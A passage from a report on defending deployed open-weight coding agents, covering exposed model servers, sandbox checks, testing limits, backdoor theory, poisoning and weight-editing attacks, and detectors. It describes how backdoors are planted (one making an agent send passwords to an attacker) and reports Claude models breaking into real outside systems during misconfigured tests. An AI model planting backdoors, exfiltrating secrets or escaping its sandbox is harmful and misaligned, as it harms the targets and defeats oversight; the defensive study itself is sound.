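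Many operators don't follow even the simplest of this advice. Researchers can measure this by contacting every address on the internet and recording which ones answer as a model server would. The most thorough study, *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), looked for open Ollama servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026. It found 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last. Over the year it found 152,137 different addresses, of which 26.4% appeared on only one day and 10.3% on at least 90 days.

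Cyera's estimate of 300,000 reachable servers is almost 19 times what Xu and colleagues found on their last day. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS (the security firm SentinelOne's research group) and the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 open Ollama hosts in 130 countries, but over 293 days. A running total like this counts a server again when its address changes, so Xu and colleagues' daily figure is a better guide to how many are open at once.

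Much of the exposure probably comes from installation instructions. Ollama's ordinary version accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but its official container image, started with the standard command, accepts them from anywhere. This may be why Cyera and MITRE described Ollama's default setting differently. Many tutorials also include steps for opening the ordinary version to the user's network. Without a firewall or gateway, anyone who finds an exposed server can use or delete its models.

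Other engines have similar problems. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 320,102 public services across 15 kinds of software. Many used insecure connections or allowed critical operations without a login.

SentinelLABS also found that 48% of the hosts it studied advertised tool calling, which it considers the most serious risk because an outsider might be able to use the tools. The figure probably overstates the danger, because Ollama lists tool calling for any model that can produce requests for tools, whether or not the owner has connected any.

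Owners rarely update open servers. For five known flaws, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses running versions older than the fix. By the last day, no more than 2.9% had a fixed version, while 30–65% had disappeared. Some owners of the missing servers may have solved the problem by closing them to outsiders, so the true repair rate could be higher. Still, the most common version over the year was 0.1.33, which dates from 2024.

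These scans cover only servers that outsiders can reach, so they presumably miss most of the carefully managed ones. There seems to be no comparable survey of how many companies restrict outbound traffic or keep passwords away from their agents.

### Testing the isolation

A mistake in a firewall rule can go unnoticed until a program tries a connection that the rule should block. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the test environments, which were supposed to have no internet access. The models' instructions said there was no access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments online.

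Three of the incidents, the earliest from April, went unnoticed until July, when Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor its partner had known about the open connection. The two victims it had managed to contact hadn't detected the break-ins either. The first review missed the fourth incident, from January, which turned up only in August. Detailed records had existed throughout, but they were little help until someone searched them for the right signs.

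These models had been told to attack a fictional target, and they ran without the public versions' safeguards. The software company's coding agent is much less likely to attack anyone, but an open connection is just as useful to an intruder or a malicious package as it was to Claude. Anthropic judged its models' behaviour to be misaligned, but also believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

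Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation, keep access keys outside the sandbox, and monitor the model's actions and network traffic in real time.

The engineer can do the same on a small scale with a script that runs inside each environment, under the same account as the engine or the agent. The script tries things that should fail, such as opening an outside website, contacting the company's database, reaching the cloud metadata address or changing the weights. It should test network access over both IPv4 and IPv6, because administrators sometimes write firewall rules for only one. If any attempt succeeds, the environment doesn't start.

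She should also run the script once on an unrestricted machine, where the same connections should work, so that she doesn't mistake a broken test for a secure sandbox. Each blocked attempt should appear in the logs on the other machine, which confirms that the monitoring works. Updates to the container software, the GPU driver or the firewall can change the result, so she should run the script after every update as well as before each job. To check for the kind of exposure Xu and colleagues measured, she can try to reach the servers from a connection outside the office.

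### What isolation cannot fix

The agent's work has to leave the sandbox for the company to use it. Suppose the agent writes a login page with a security hole. The sandbox's controls don't catch this, even when they work correctly, because the agent sends no data to an unauthorized recipient and touches no forbidden file. A developer then accepts the code, and the company installs it on its customers' systems, where the sandbox offers no protection. Rescorla lists false or dangerous results among the things a malicious model provider could produce, and running the model locally doesn't prevent them.

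The risk is greater when a program accepts the output without a person reading it. Many software companies have a server that automatically builds and tests each proposed change, and it often holds the passwords for publishing new versions. If that server runs the agent's code, code from a sandbox with no secrets is now running on a machine that holds many. The company should treat a change from the agent like one from an unknown outsider. It should run the first tests in another sealed environment and make the publishing passwords available only after a developer has approved the change.

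The developer's review is then the main protection, but people miss subtle mistakes in long changes, especially when the agent's earlier work has been good. The company can limit the consequences by keeping the agent away from code that handles logins, payments and encryption, or by requiring a second reviewer for changes to that code. A wrong answer to a question is harder to contain, because a firewall can't stop a developer from believing an agent that wrongly says a library is safe to use.

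## Mathematical limits on testing and inspection

A sandbox can't stop the agent from writing insecure code, so the software company's engineer also has to examine the model itself. She can run it on many prompts and check the answers, or she can inspect its weights. Both methods have mathematical limits, and the limits on testing apply even if nobody has tampered with the model.

### How many calls a test needs

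Suppose a fault appears with probability *p* each time the company calls the model. One call is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent calls are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault appears once in 100,000 calls on average, a test of 10,000 calls has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. Even 100,000 calls have only a 63% chance, and it takes about 300,000 to reach 95%. If each call is a five-minute coding job and the company can run 20 at once, 300,000 calls would take 52 days.

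The same formula shows what a test without failures is worth. The engineer looks for the fault rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening, so she sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is known as the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. After 10,000 clean calls, the engineer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 3 in 10,000. A company whose agents make 40,000 calls every working day, or about 10 million a year, could still have up to 3,000 faults a year within that limit.

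The problem is older than language models. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the very low failure rates that such software needs.

### What the formula assumes

The rule of three works only if the test calls are a random sample of the calls the company will really make. This matters because faults in language models tend to cluster on a few inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave models thousands of variants of the same school mathematics problems. On a problem about mixing sugar and water in a given ratio, 86% of one Qwen model's failures came from variants in which the water term was 1. The model treated the ratio as a conversion from cups to teaspoons. If the engineer runs 500 prompts 20 times each, she makes 10,000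 calls but tests only 500 inputs. For faults that depend on the input, her upper bound is closer to 3 in 500 than to 3 in 10,000.

She also has to recognise a fault when it appears. If her checking program detects only half of the insecure code the agent writes, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Clustering can also reduce the number of calls a test needs. Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% would take about 10 million ordinary calls. Kim and colleagues' program learns which inputs tend to cause failures, tests those more often and corrects the final estimate for the uneven sampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer calls. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses signals inside the model to focus more of the test on unfinished answers that seem likely to go wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language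 Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer and uses the highest values to predict what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many prompts.

The engineer may worry more about kinds of fault that she has never seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next job will produce a new kind of failure. The bound changes after each test job, and its guarantee holds whenever she decides to stop. The rule of three doesn't hold if she fixes each fault and restarts the count until she gets a clean run, because each restart gives her another chance to get one by luck. Li and colleagues tried their method on records of real coding agents, so it suits the company's case well. But the test jobs must still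 resemble the real ones, or differ from them in a known way.

### Why ordinary tests miss triggers

A backdoor breaks this assumption because the attacker decides when the trigger appears. If the trigger is a meaningless sequence of three tokens, ordinary prompts will almost never contain it. 10,000 clean calls therefore show that the fault is rare in ordinary use, but not what will happen when someone puts the sequence into a web page or software package that the agent reads.

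Testing every possible trigger is impractical. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are 150,000³, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, three-token sequences. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take more than 100,000 years. Packing 1,000 sequences into each prompt would reduce this to about a century, but adding a fourth token to the trigger would multiply the time by 150,000. The engineer also wouldn't know the trigger's length or whether it was a fixed sequence. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, list earlier backdoors that responded to the topic of a prompt or to events after the model's training data ended.

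The faster testing methods may not help here, because they use failures, or signs of approaching failure, to find more failures. A well-hidden backdoor may give no sign until the whole trigger is present. But an auditor who has the weights can search them for traces of the backdoor instead of guessing blindly. Whether an attacker can avoid leaving any usable trace is a question for cryptography.

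### The signature-based backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. Its main example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier to approve or reject loans. A dishonest company could replace the agreed training procedure with one that produces both a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the classifier's decision on any loan application by making a small change, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

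The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the dishonest company's classifiers from honestly trained ones. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter, which roughly measures the key's length. For every such test *A*, the difference

|Pr[*A* flags a backdoored model] − Pr[*A* flags a clean model]|

must shrink faster than one divided by any fixed power of that parameter. A test that flags everything fails this standard just as surely as one that flags nothing.

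The definition has two versions. With query (black-box) access, the auditor can only send inputs and read the answers. With full (white-box) access, she can also examine every weight.

The first construction works for any classifier, but it is proven undetectable only to auditors who are limited to queries. The attacker adds a small circuit that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on it. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the classifier and gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, the original classifier answers. The auditor would have to forge a signature to see any difference by sending inputs. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

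Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone create new ones. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because the attacker can set the weights so that the usual training method leaves them unchanged.

But an auditor with the weights may be able to see the signature-checking circuit, which Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues consider easy to find (*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, 2026). Even after finding it, the auditor can't produce an input that triggers it. The software company has the weights of its Qwen copy, so this theorem doesn't prevent the engineer from finding such a circuit. It does limit her prompt tests, because each prompt is only a query.

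### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues' other backdoors stay hidden even from an inspector with full access to the model, but only in very simple networks. Both networks have one hidden layer with random weights, and training changes only the output layer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random weights. The tampered weights look like ordinary noise but contain a faint pattern along a secret direction, and moving an input in that direction changes the answer.

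One construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes the random layer's results through cosine functions. Detecting its pattern would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use the same problems to protect data against future quantum computers. The other construction applies to networks of ReLUs, simple units that replace negative numbers with zero. Its security depends on how hard it is to find a hidden direction in which random data vary slightly more than expected, a problem called sparse PCA.

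These backdoors have weaknesses that the signature version doesn't. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that in the Fourier construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better.

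Later researchers have extended the results to larger networks:

| Result | Models covered | Auditor's access | Basis for undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Networks with one random hidden layer | Full | Lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024 | Networks whose developer obfuscates them, with an extension to language models | Full | Indistinguishability obfuscation |
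| Choudhary and colleagues, 2026 | Trained image classifiers | Full | Sparse PCA |
| Eggen and colleagues, 2026 | Trained image classifiers | Full | A conjecture |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026 | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two other restrictions | Full | A proof that holds even against unlimited computing power |

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the engineer's case. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. The paper's theorem assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets, so obfuscation alone isn't suspicious. For language models, the method also requires a way to hide a signal in normal-looking text. Known methods for this kind of obfuscation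 are far too slow for practical use, and the developers of ordinary open-weight models don't use it.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, use more realistic networks, including transformers. Most language models are transformers, but the ones in this paper classify images. The attacker plants a faint pattern in some of the weights and covers it with random noise. The proof shows that no efficient test can tell this model from a copy with only the noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that normal training doesn't produce such a noisy copy. This matters in practice because an auditor with the original weights can see at once that someone has changed them, even if she can't tell why. The backdoored models were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. Eggen and colleagues hide their own backdoor along directions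 that the network has already learned, but they only conjecture that detecting it is infeasible.

Bogdanov and colleagues' attack makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which could help someone fool an image-matching system. Their proof relies on a first layer of fixed random numbers, but a language model learns its first layer during training.

Researchers have also put cryptographic backdoors into transformer language models. Eggen and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Draguns and colleagues that builds the cryptographic check into the weights. Nobody without the secret can efficiently find the trigger, even with full access, but an auditor might still notice that something is there. No result in the table proves whether an attacker could hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from someone who can read its weights.

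### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some pairs. Suppose an attacker has corrupted its answer to 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 57, and asks for 20 + 57 and 30 − 57 instead. Adding the results, 77 and −27, gives 50. The attacker couldn't predict these questions, so the program probably answers them correctly. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

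The method works because addition has a regular structure that connects the answer to one question with the answers to others. The 2024 proofs cover tasks in which the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple logical rules such as small decision trees. Writing a secure login page has no known structure of this kind, so nobody can work out what the agent should have written by combining the answers to several random programming questions.

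A simpler method in the 2022 paper adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers, which can stop a small trigger from working. But the defender has to know roughly how large a change the attacker makes, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change.

### Detecting a trigger as it arrives

A defender could also check each request as it comes in. This is easier than examining the model in advance, because a request that carries out an attack contains the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. The attacker first chooses a normal function and a source of inputs. One input is then picked at random as the trigger, and the attacker makes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on almost all other inputs. The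 defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win reliably if the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of functions is by the size of the largest set of inputs that it can label in every possible way. The defender repeatedly learns the function from small random samples, predicts the answer to the suspicious input each time, and takes a majority vote. This works because small samples are unlikely to include any other input that the backdoor has changed.

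With realistic computing power, the defender can win the game whenever an efficient algorithm can learn that family of functions from examples. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the family of all circuits of reasonable size, which is broad enough to include the computations of large neural networks. The game favours the defender in one respect, because the trigger is picked at random rather than chosen by the attacker, as it would be in a real attack.

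### Backdoors that come from poisoned training data

The attacks in the theorems require control over the weights, the random numbers or the software that prepares the model. An outsider who only slips bad examples into someone else's training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who teach the trigger rule only through the labels on training examples. If the model can learn the rule this way, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it too by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, so the attack fails.

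Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The proof covers how to reconstruct the trigger rule from examples, but not how to discover that a backdoor exists. The engineer has no labelled triggers when she downloads her copy of Qwen, though she might get some from her logs after an attack and could then try to build a filter that recognises new triggers. The result also doesn't cover the case where a community account edits the weights directly.

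### No universal detector

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can find every backdoor in every kind of model, so a company that guarantees its scanner can is promising too much. But the theorems describe the best a skilled attacker could do, and most known backdoors in language models come from ordinary training on poisoned examples and are not hidden by cryptography. Petrowitsch and colleagues accept that no detector can be complete, yet by comparing weights with those of the original model, they found strong clues to nearly all the backdoors they had planted. The engineer can use such a tool to reject a model with a badly hidden backdoor. If the tool finds nothing, she still needs to know which kinds of backdoor it can detect before she gives the agent more access.

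## Experiments that plant hidden behaviour in models and try to find it

Researchers test detectors by planting known kinds of backdoors in models, whereas the theorems concern what a skilled attacker could hide in principle. Because the researchers know which models they altered and how, they can count the backdoors a detector finds and the clean models it wrongly flags.

### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

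Some attackers publish poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to train a model on it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that as few as 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor this way, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Find It’s Shockingly Easy to Cause AI to Lose Its Mind*. The trigger made the model write gibberish, a much simpler behaviour than writing insecure code. Particle News' *anthropic led study finds 250 poisoned files can backdoor large ai models* reports that models with 600 million to 13 billion weights were equally vulnerable. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data, so a bigger training set gave no protection. Retraining on clean data weakened the backdoor in some cases but did not reliably remove it.

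Anyone with a copy of a finished model can also train it further on poisoned examples. In *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, the security company ProjectDiscovery describes doing this in 2026 to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. It used 625 training examples, 125 of them poisoned, and the training took about two and a half hours and cost about $8. The company then connected the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a trigger appeared, the agent sent the project's passwords to a server the company controlled. In tests, the model responded to the trigger all 50 times and handled all 50 ordinary requests correctly. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, 15 poisoned examples among 1,500 produced a backdoor that worked 75–98% of the time.

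The backdoored model contained only a web address, from which the agent downloaded the program that stole the passwords. Whoever controls the address can replace that program months later without changing the model. A loose egress allowlist could have let the download through because the address was on a widely trusted site, though a strict one would still have stopped the program from sending the passwords out.

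Digital Trends reports that Katie Paxton-Fear of Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model reliably write code that attackers could take over. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada reports using an adapter to plant a backdoor in five open-weight models of different designs, all of which otherwise behaved normally.

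An attacker can even skip the training and edit the weights directly. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents Lazarus, a method that changes fewer than ten neurons. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and some of its weights determine when it responds while others determine what it adds to the output. Many neurons are dormant and contribute almost nothing to ordinary answers, so an attacker can reuse them without harming the model's normal work. The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, using 23 recorded agent sessions as examples. The edited model then produced the unwanted command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none that didn't.

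The edit worked less well on Qwen3.6-27B, where the success rate was 51% with 23 examples and 84% with 2,393. These figures measure how often the model predicts the command in a recorded session, not how often a complete attack would succeed. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, discovered the basic idea on its own in February 2026, and the researchers spent the following months developing and testing it.

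Some newer models have a memory component, which gives attackers another place to hide a backdoor. The component looks up stored values for parts of the input and passes them through a gate into the rest of the network. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor confined to this component. In a small test model, restoring the memory's original values cut the attack's success rate to 0.15%, while feeding the altered memory's output into a clean model produced a success rate of 96.60%. A detector that examines only the usual layers could miss such a backdoor.

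### What ordinary tests show

Zeng and colleagues also ran the edited Qwen model on normal tasks, including AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs for agents.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Edited, with the trigger in the user's request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% |
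| Edited, with the trigger in text the agent meets while working | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |

The drop on Terminal-Bench is four of 88 tasks, and the agent tried each task only once, so the drop could easily be chance. An engineer who saw it in a quantised copy would probably blame the quantisation.

Measuring the model's predictions more closely may not help either. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) took 332 seconds to alter about 0.0002% of the weights of Microsoft's Phi-2 so that a trigger made the model output a fixed word. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position.

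But direct editing doesn't always work. With the standard settings, Tanveer got the exact planted output from eight of 18 models. A few others produced it with different settings or a different trigger, and some runs were incomplete. Longer outputs were harder to plant. Phi-2 learned the single word in 300 steps but had not learned to produce a complete tool request after 10,000.

### Backdoors that appear only after quantisation

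Quantisation rounds many slightly different weights to the same value, so two full-precision models that behave differently can become the same quantised model. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 and 2025 that an attacker can exploit this by publishing a model that behaves well until a user quantises it. Other researchers have since built models that start misbehaving when a user fine-tunes them.

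Such attacks are another reason for the software company's engineer to test the exact quantised file she plans to deploy, even if she made it herself. Quantising Alibaba's original release still protects her from such attacks by third parties, because the attacker has to control the full-precision weights.

Rounding can also destroy a backdoor by accident. In three models where Tanveer's planted output had worked, it no longer appeared in full after simulated rounding to 8 or 4 bits. The test used a simple rounding rule, not the methods people use to make GGUF files, and the edits had not been designed to survive rounding. An attacker who expects users to quantise the model can plan for rounding.

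### Recovering the trigger from the model's own output

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that no tool yet detects backdoors reliably. Several promising tools now exist, though, and they differ mainly in what the auditor needs to start.

The least demanding method needs only the model package. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, including poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens and collects the pieces of text that keep recurring. This gives it a manageable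 list of candidate triggers, so it doesn't have to search every possible sequence of tokens.

It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and computes the average of

*L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*.

*A* is the amount of attention that flows from the question to the candidate inside the network. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *H* is the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. *D* falls as the model becomes less likely to give its normal answer. The Greek letters weight each term. Candidates with low totals are likely triggers, so the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring ones changes the model's behaviour.

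The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. In the fixed-sentence test, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

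The detection rate is high partly because the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, since part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. The scanner missed five fixed-sentence backdoors, mainly because the trigger never stood out among the recurring pieces of text or didn't make the final ten.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour is true only of the search. The final step used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so somebody had to decide beforehand which kinds of behaviour to look for. A backdoor that made the agent recommend a dangerous library would need its own measure.

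The scanner also depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples, and a model whose weights were edited directly may not have memorised any. Tanveer ran a much smaller version of the memory test, with 39 samples from each model. The planted sentence appeared in 31 of the samples from a model trained on poisoned data, but the trigger appeared in none. Neither appeared in the samples from a model with edited weights.

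Other methods get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method applied to two backdoored models published by other researchers. It produced phrases related to each trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor who tried the phrases and saw nothing happen might wrongly dismiss them as clues.

### What a reference checkpoint adds

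An auditor who has a reference checkpoint can subtract its weights from those of the model being checked. If someone has edited only a few neurons, almost all the differences are zero and the edits stand out, even if the model behaves normally. Tanveer's altered Phi-2 made nearly the same predictions as the original on ordinary prompts, but the change in one row of its weights was 226 standard deviations above the average.

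Quantisation will make the engineer's copy differ from Alibaba's original in nearly every weight, but she can convert the copy back to full precision and look at the pattern of differences. Zeng and colleagues point out that quantisation and fine-tuning change weights broadly, whereas a Lazarus edit changes a few groups of weights by a lot. A rounding error should also never be much larger than the gap between neighbouring rounded values, so a bigger difference needs another explanation.

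A fine-tuned model is harder to judge because its publisher openly changed it, so differences from the original are expected. Tanveer took two fine-tunes made in much the same way, one with a backdoor and one harmless, and compared each with the original. The comparison flagged both. Their largest differences were almost equal, at 14.6 and 14.1 standard deviations, and the same number of weight matrices had changed in each. Subtracting the original's weights shows where a model has changed, but the auditor still has to work out what the changes do.

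### Reading triggers from fine-tuned weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to read the trigger from the weight differences without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it.

The idea is that a model which has learned to watch for a token must have changed in the early layers that read that token. Let Δ*W* be the change in one of these weight matrices, and let *x*(*k*) be the signal that reaches the matrix when the input ends in token *k*. The auditor measures this signal once, on the trusted base model. The size of the product,

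*σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W x*(*k*)‖,

shows how strongly the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.

This number is almost useless alone, because every fine-tune of a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore uses the clean fine-tunes to find each token's normal average *μ*(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*), and ranks the tokens by

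*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).

In three cases tested both ways, the adjusted score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

For the main test, Khilar fixed the method before making new backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Each backdoor made the model agree with a user's wrong answer to a geography question. The training data also contained decoys, phrases that resembled the trigger but came with honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by noticing an unusual phrase. In all 14 backdoored models, the token that the method ranked first among tens of thousands was part of the real trigger.

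False alarms depended on how the clean models had been trained. The original version of the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which had learned at a slower rate than the ones used for comparison. A version that corrected for the overall size of the weight changes flagged none. Undoing the weight changes the method measures doesn't repair the model. When Khilar restored all those weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, because other layers also carried it.

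### Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

Petrowitsch and colleagues look for the hidden behaviour more than for the trigger. Their auditor has the suspect model and its base model, but no clean fine-tunes. For each layer, their best method finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed the layer's output, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model mention whales, "whale" should be near the top of at least one list. The translation uses a matrix, estimated from the base model, that approximates how the remaining layers transform a signal before it reaches the model's output.

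Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them by two training methods, and made a second version of each that they trained to look normal on prompts without the trigger. In 11 of these 12 settings, the method ranked a word that hinted at the backdoor among its top ten. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise them among many unrelated ones, and the experiment doesn't measure how often a person or program would do so. The researchers therefore call the ranking a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector.

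Their most useful addition may be the control models, one for each backdoor, trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones. It had found a phrase that the models had learned to recognise but that didn't cause harmful behaviour. Before rejecting a model, an auditor should check that the suspicious phrase changes the model's behaviour.

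### Screening adapters with labelled examples

An adapter is already a record of what changed, so an auditor can inspect it without subtracting anything. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use statistics about the adapter's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. A backdoor teaches one simple rule, so they expected more of the adapter's strength to lie in a single direction. One of their statistics is

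*E* = *σ*₁ / (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + … + *σᵣ*),

the largest singular value's share of the total. They compute five such numbers for each of four weight matrices in one layer and train a simple classifier on the resulting 20.

The auditor needs 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters to train a classifier for each base model. The researchers trained classifiers for three models with 2 to 3 billion weights and tested each classifier on another 50 harmless and 50 poisoned adapters. The classifiers made no mistakes in the 300 cases.

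The perfect score shows only that the classifier can detect new examples of attacks it was trained on. The poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger, at the same poisoning rates, as the training adapters, and the harmless ones came from some of the same datasets. The software company's engineer wouldn't have the resources to make hundreds of training adapters for each popular model, though a large hub such as Hugging Face would.

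### AI systems as auditors

An engineer could also ask another AI system to do the whole audit. Zeng and colleagues gave 114 Lazarus-edited models and 103 unedited ones to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The auditing system received one model at a time and had up to two hours to inspect the model's weights and run it. It had no reference checkpoint and no hint about the attack, and could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The last column below also counts four audits that failed.

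| Auditor | Models | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both systems were far more likely to flag an edited model than a clean one. As with file scanners, though, most alarms would be false if such edits were rare. If 1 model in 1,000 were edited, only about 7% of Astra's alarms would be correct. Astra never rated a model clean. Opus did, but 47 of the models it rated clean had backdoors, so a clean rating from Opus lowers the odds that a model was edited by only a little more than half.

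The researchers then built an ordinary program that checks for five of the signs of these edits, such as a neuron with unusually large weights or one that pushes the output towards a particular token. On 66 models not used to train it, the program caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones. It doesn't need a reference checkpoint, but it does need training on known examples of the attack. The researchers made all the edited models by applying variants of the same edit to three base models, so the test doesn't show how well the program would recognise a different kind of edit.

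### Finding a backdoor and clearing a model

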